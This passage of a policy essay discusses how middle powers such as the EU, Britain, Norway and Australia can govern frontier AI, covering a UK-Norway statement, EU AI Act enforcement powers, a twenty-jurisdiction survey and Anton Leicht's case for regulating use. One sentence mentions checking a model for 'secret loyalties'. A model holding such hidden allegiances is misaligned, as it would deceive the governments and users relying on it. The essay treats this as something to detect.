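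Britain and Norway made a more practical agreement on 12 November. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers shared work on computing facilities, chips, military AI and the testing of advanced models. This cooperation could give each country another partner and more independent knowledge of what foreign models can do. But the statement creates no legal rights or obligations and sets no budget. The ministers referred to shared democratic values but planned no role for parliament or the courts in overseeing joint military systems.

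### What regulation can achieve

The EU has stronger legal powers over general-purpose AI models than any other middle power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. By comparison, a house of Australia's parliament can fine a company at most A$25,000 for contempt. But withdrawing a model would deprive Europeans of it, so the threat of withdrawal is weakest when the model has no good substitute.

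Other middle powers have much less authority. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, up to 30 July 2026. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, test models, and report serious incidents, and for prohibitions with ways to detect violations. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22 percent of all provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Several countries have bodies that can test models, but almost none can act on what they find.

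Anton Leicht doubts that stronger regulation would help. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, middle powers never had much influence over frontier developers through domestic law, and trying to regulate them this way is now counterproductive. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the AI Act, and enforcing it against American companies would be politically risky. International agreements can't bind a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Technology rules could once spread abroad because few politicians paid attention to them, but AI is now too prominent for that. Leicht also thinks the drive for sovereign AI could leave middle powers on a "permanent periphery".

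The dispute depends partly on whether a company would change its model worldwide to sell it in Europe. Many companies rebuilt their systems to meet the EU's data protection law and then used them everywhere. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that AI is different, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra documents only for Europe. They also cite a reply that the EU's code of practice for these models sets safety measures for the model itself, so a separate European version would be expensive.

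Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter for customers everywhere after the June order, which shows that a government can change a model worldwide. But the United States could block all exports of Fable 5, whereas the EU could only close the European market. This supports Leicht's view that middle powers have limited influence over how companies build their models.

Leicht recommends that middle powers govern how people use AI instead. This would do little to stop a foreign government from withdrawing a model, but it is well suited to restraining leaders at home. A parliament doesn't need OpenAI's consent to stop police from using facial recognition at protests or to make ministries keep logs. It would still need help from the developer, or from an independent evaluator with access, to check a model for secret loyalties.

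Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions on what people do with AI are nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what AI systems can do, so most countries already regulate mainly how people use AI, as Leicht recommends. But the survey leaves out defence and national security, because AI laws often exempt them and governments keep many of the relevant rules secret. So it can't show how well these countries have limited AI in their armies and intelligence services.
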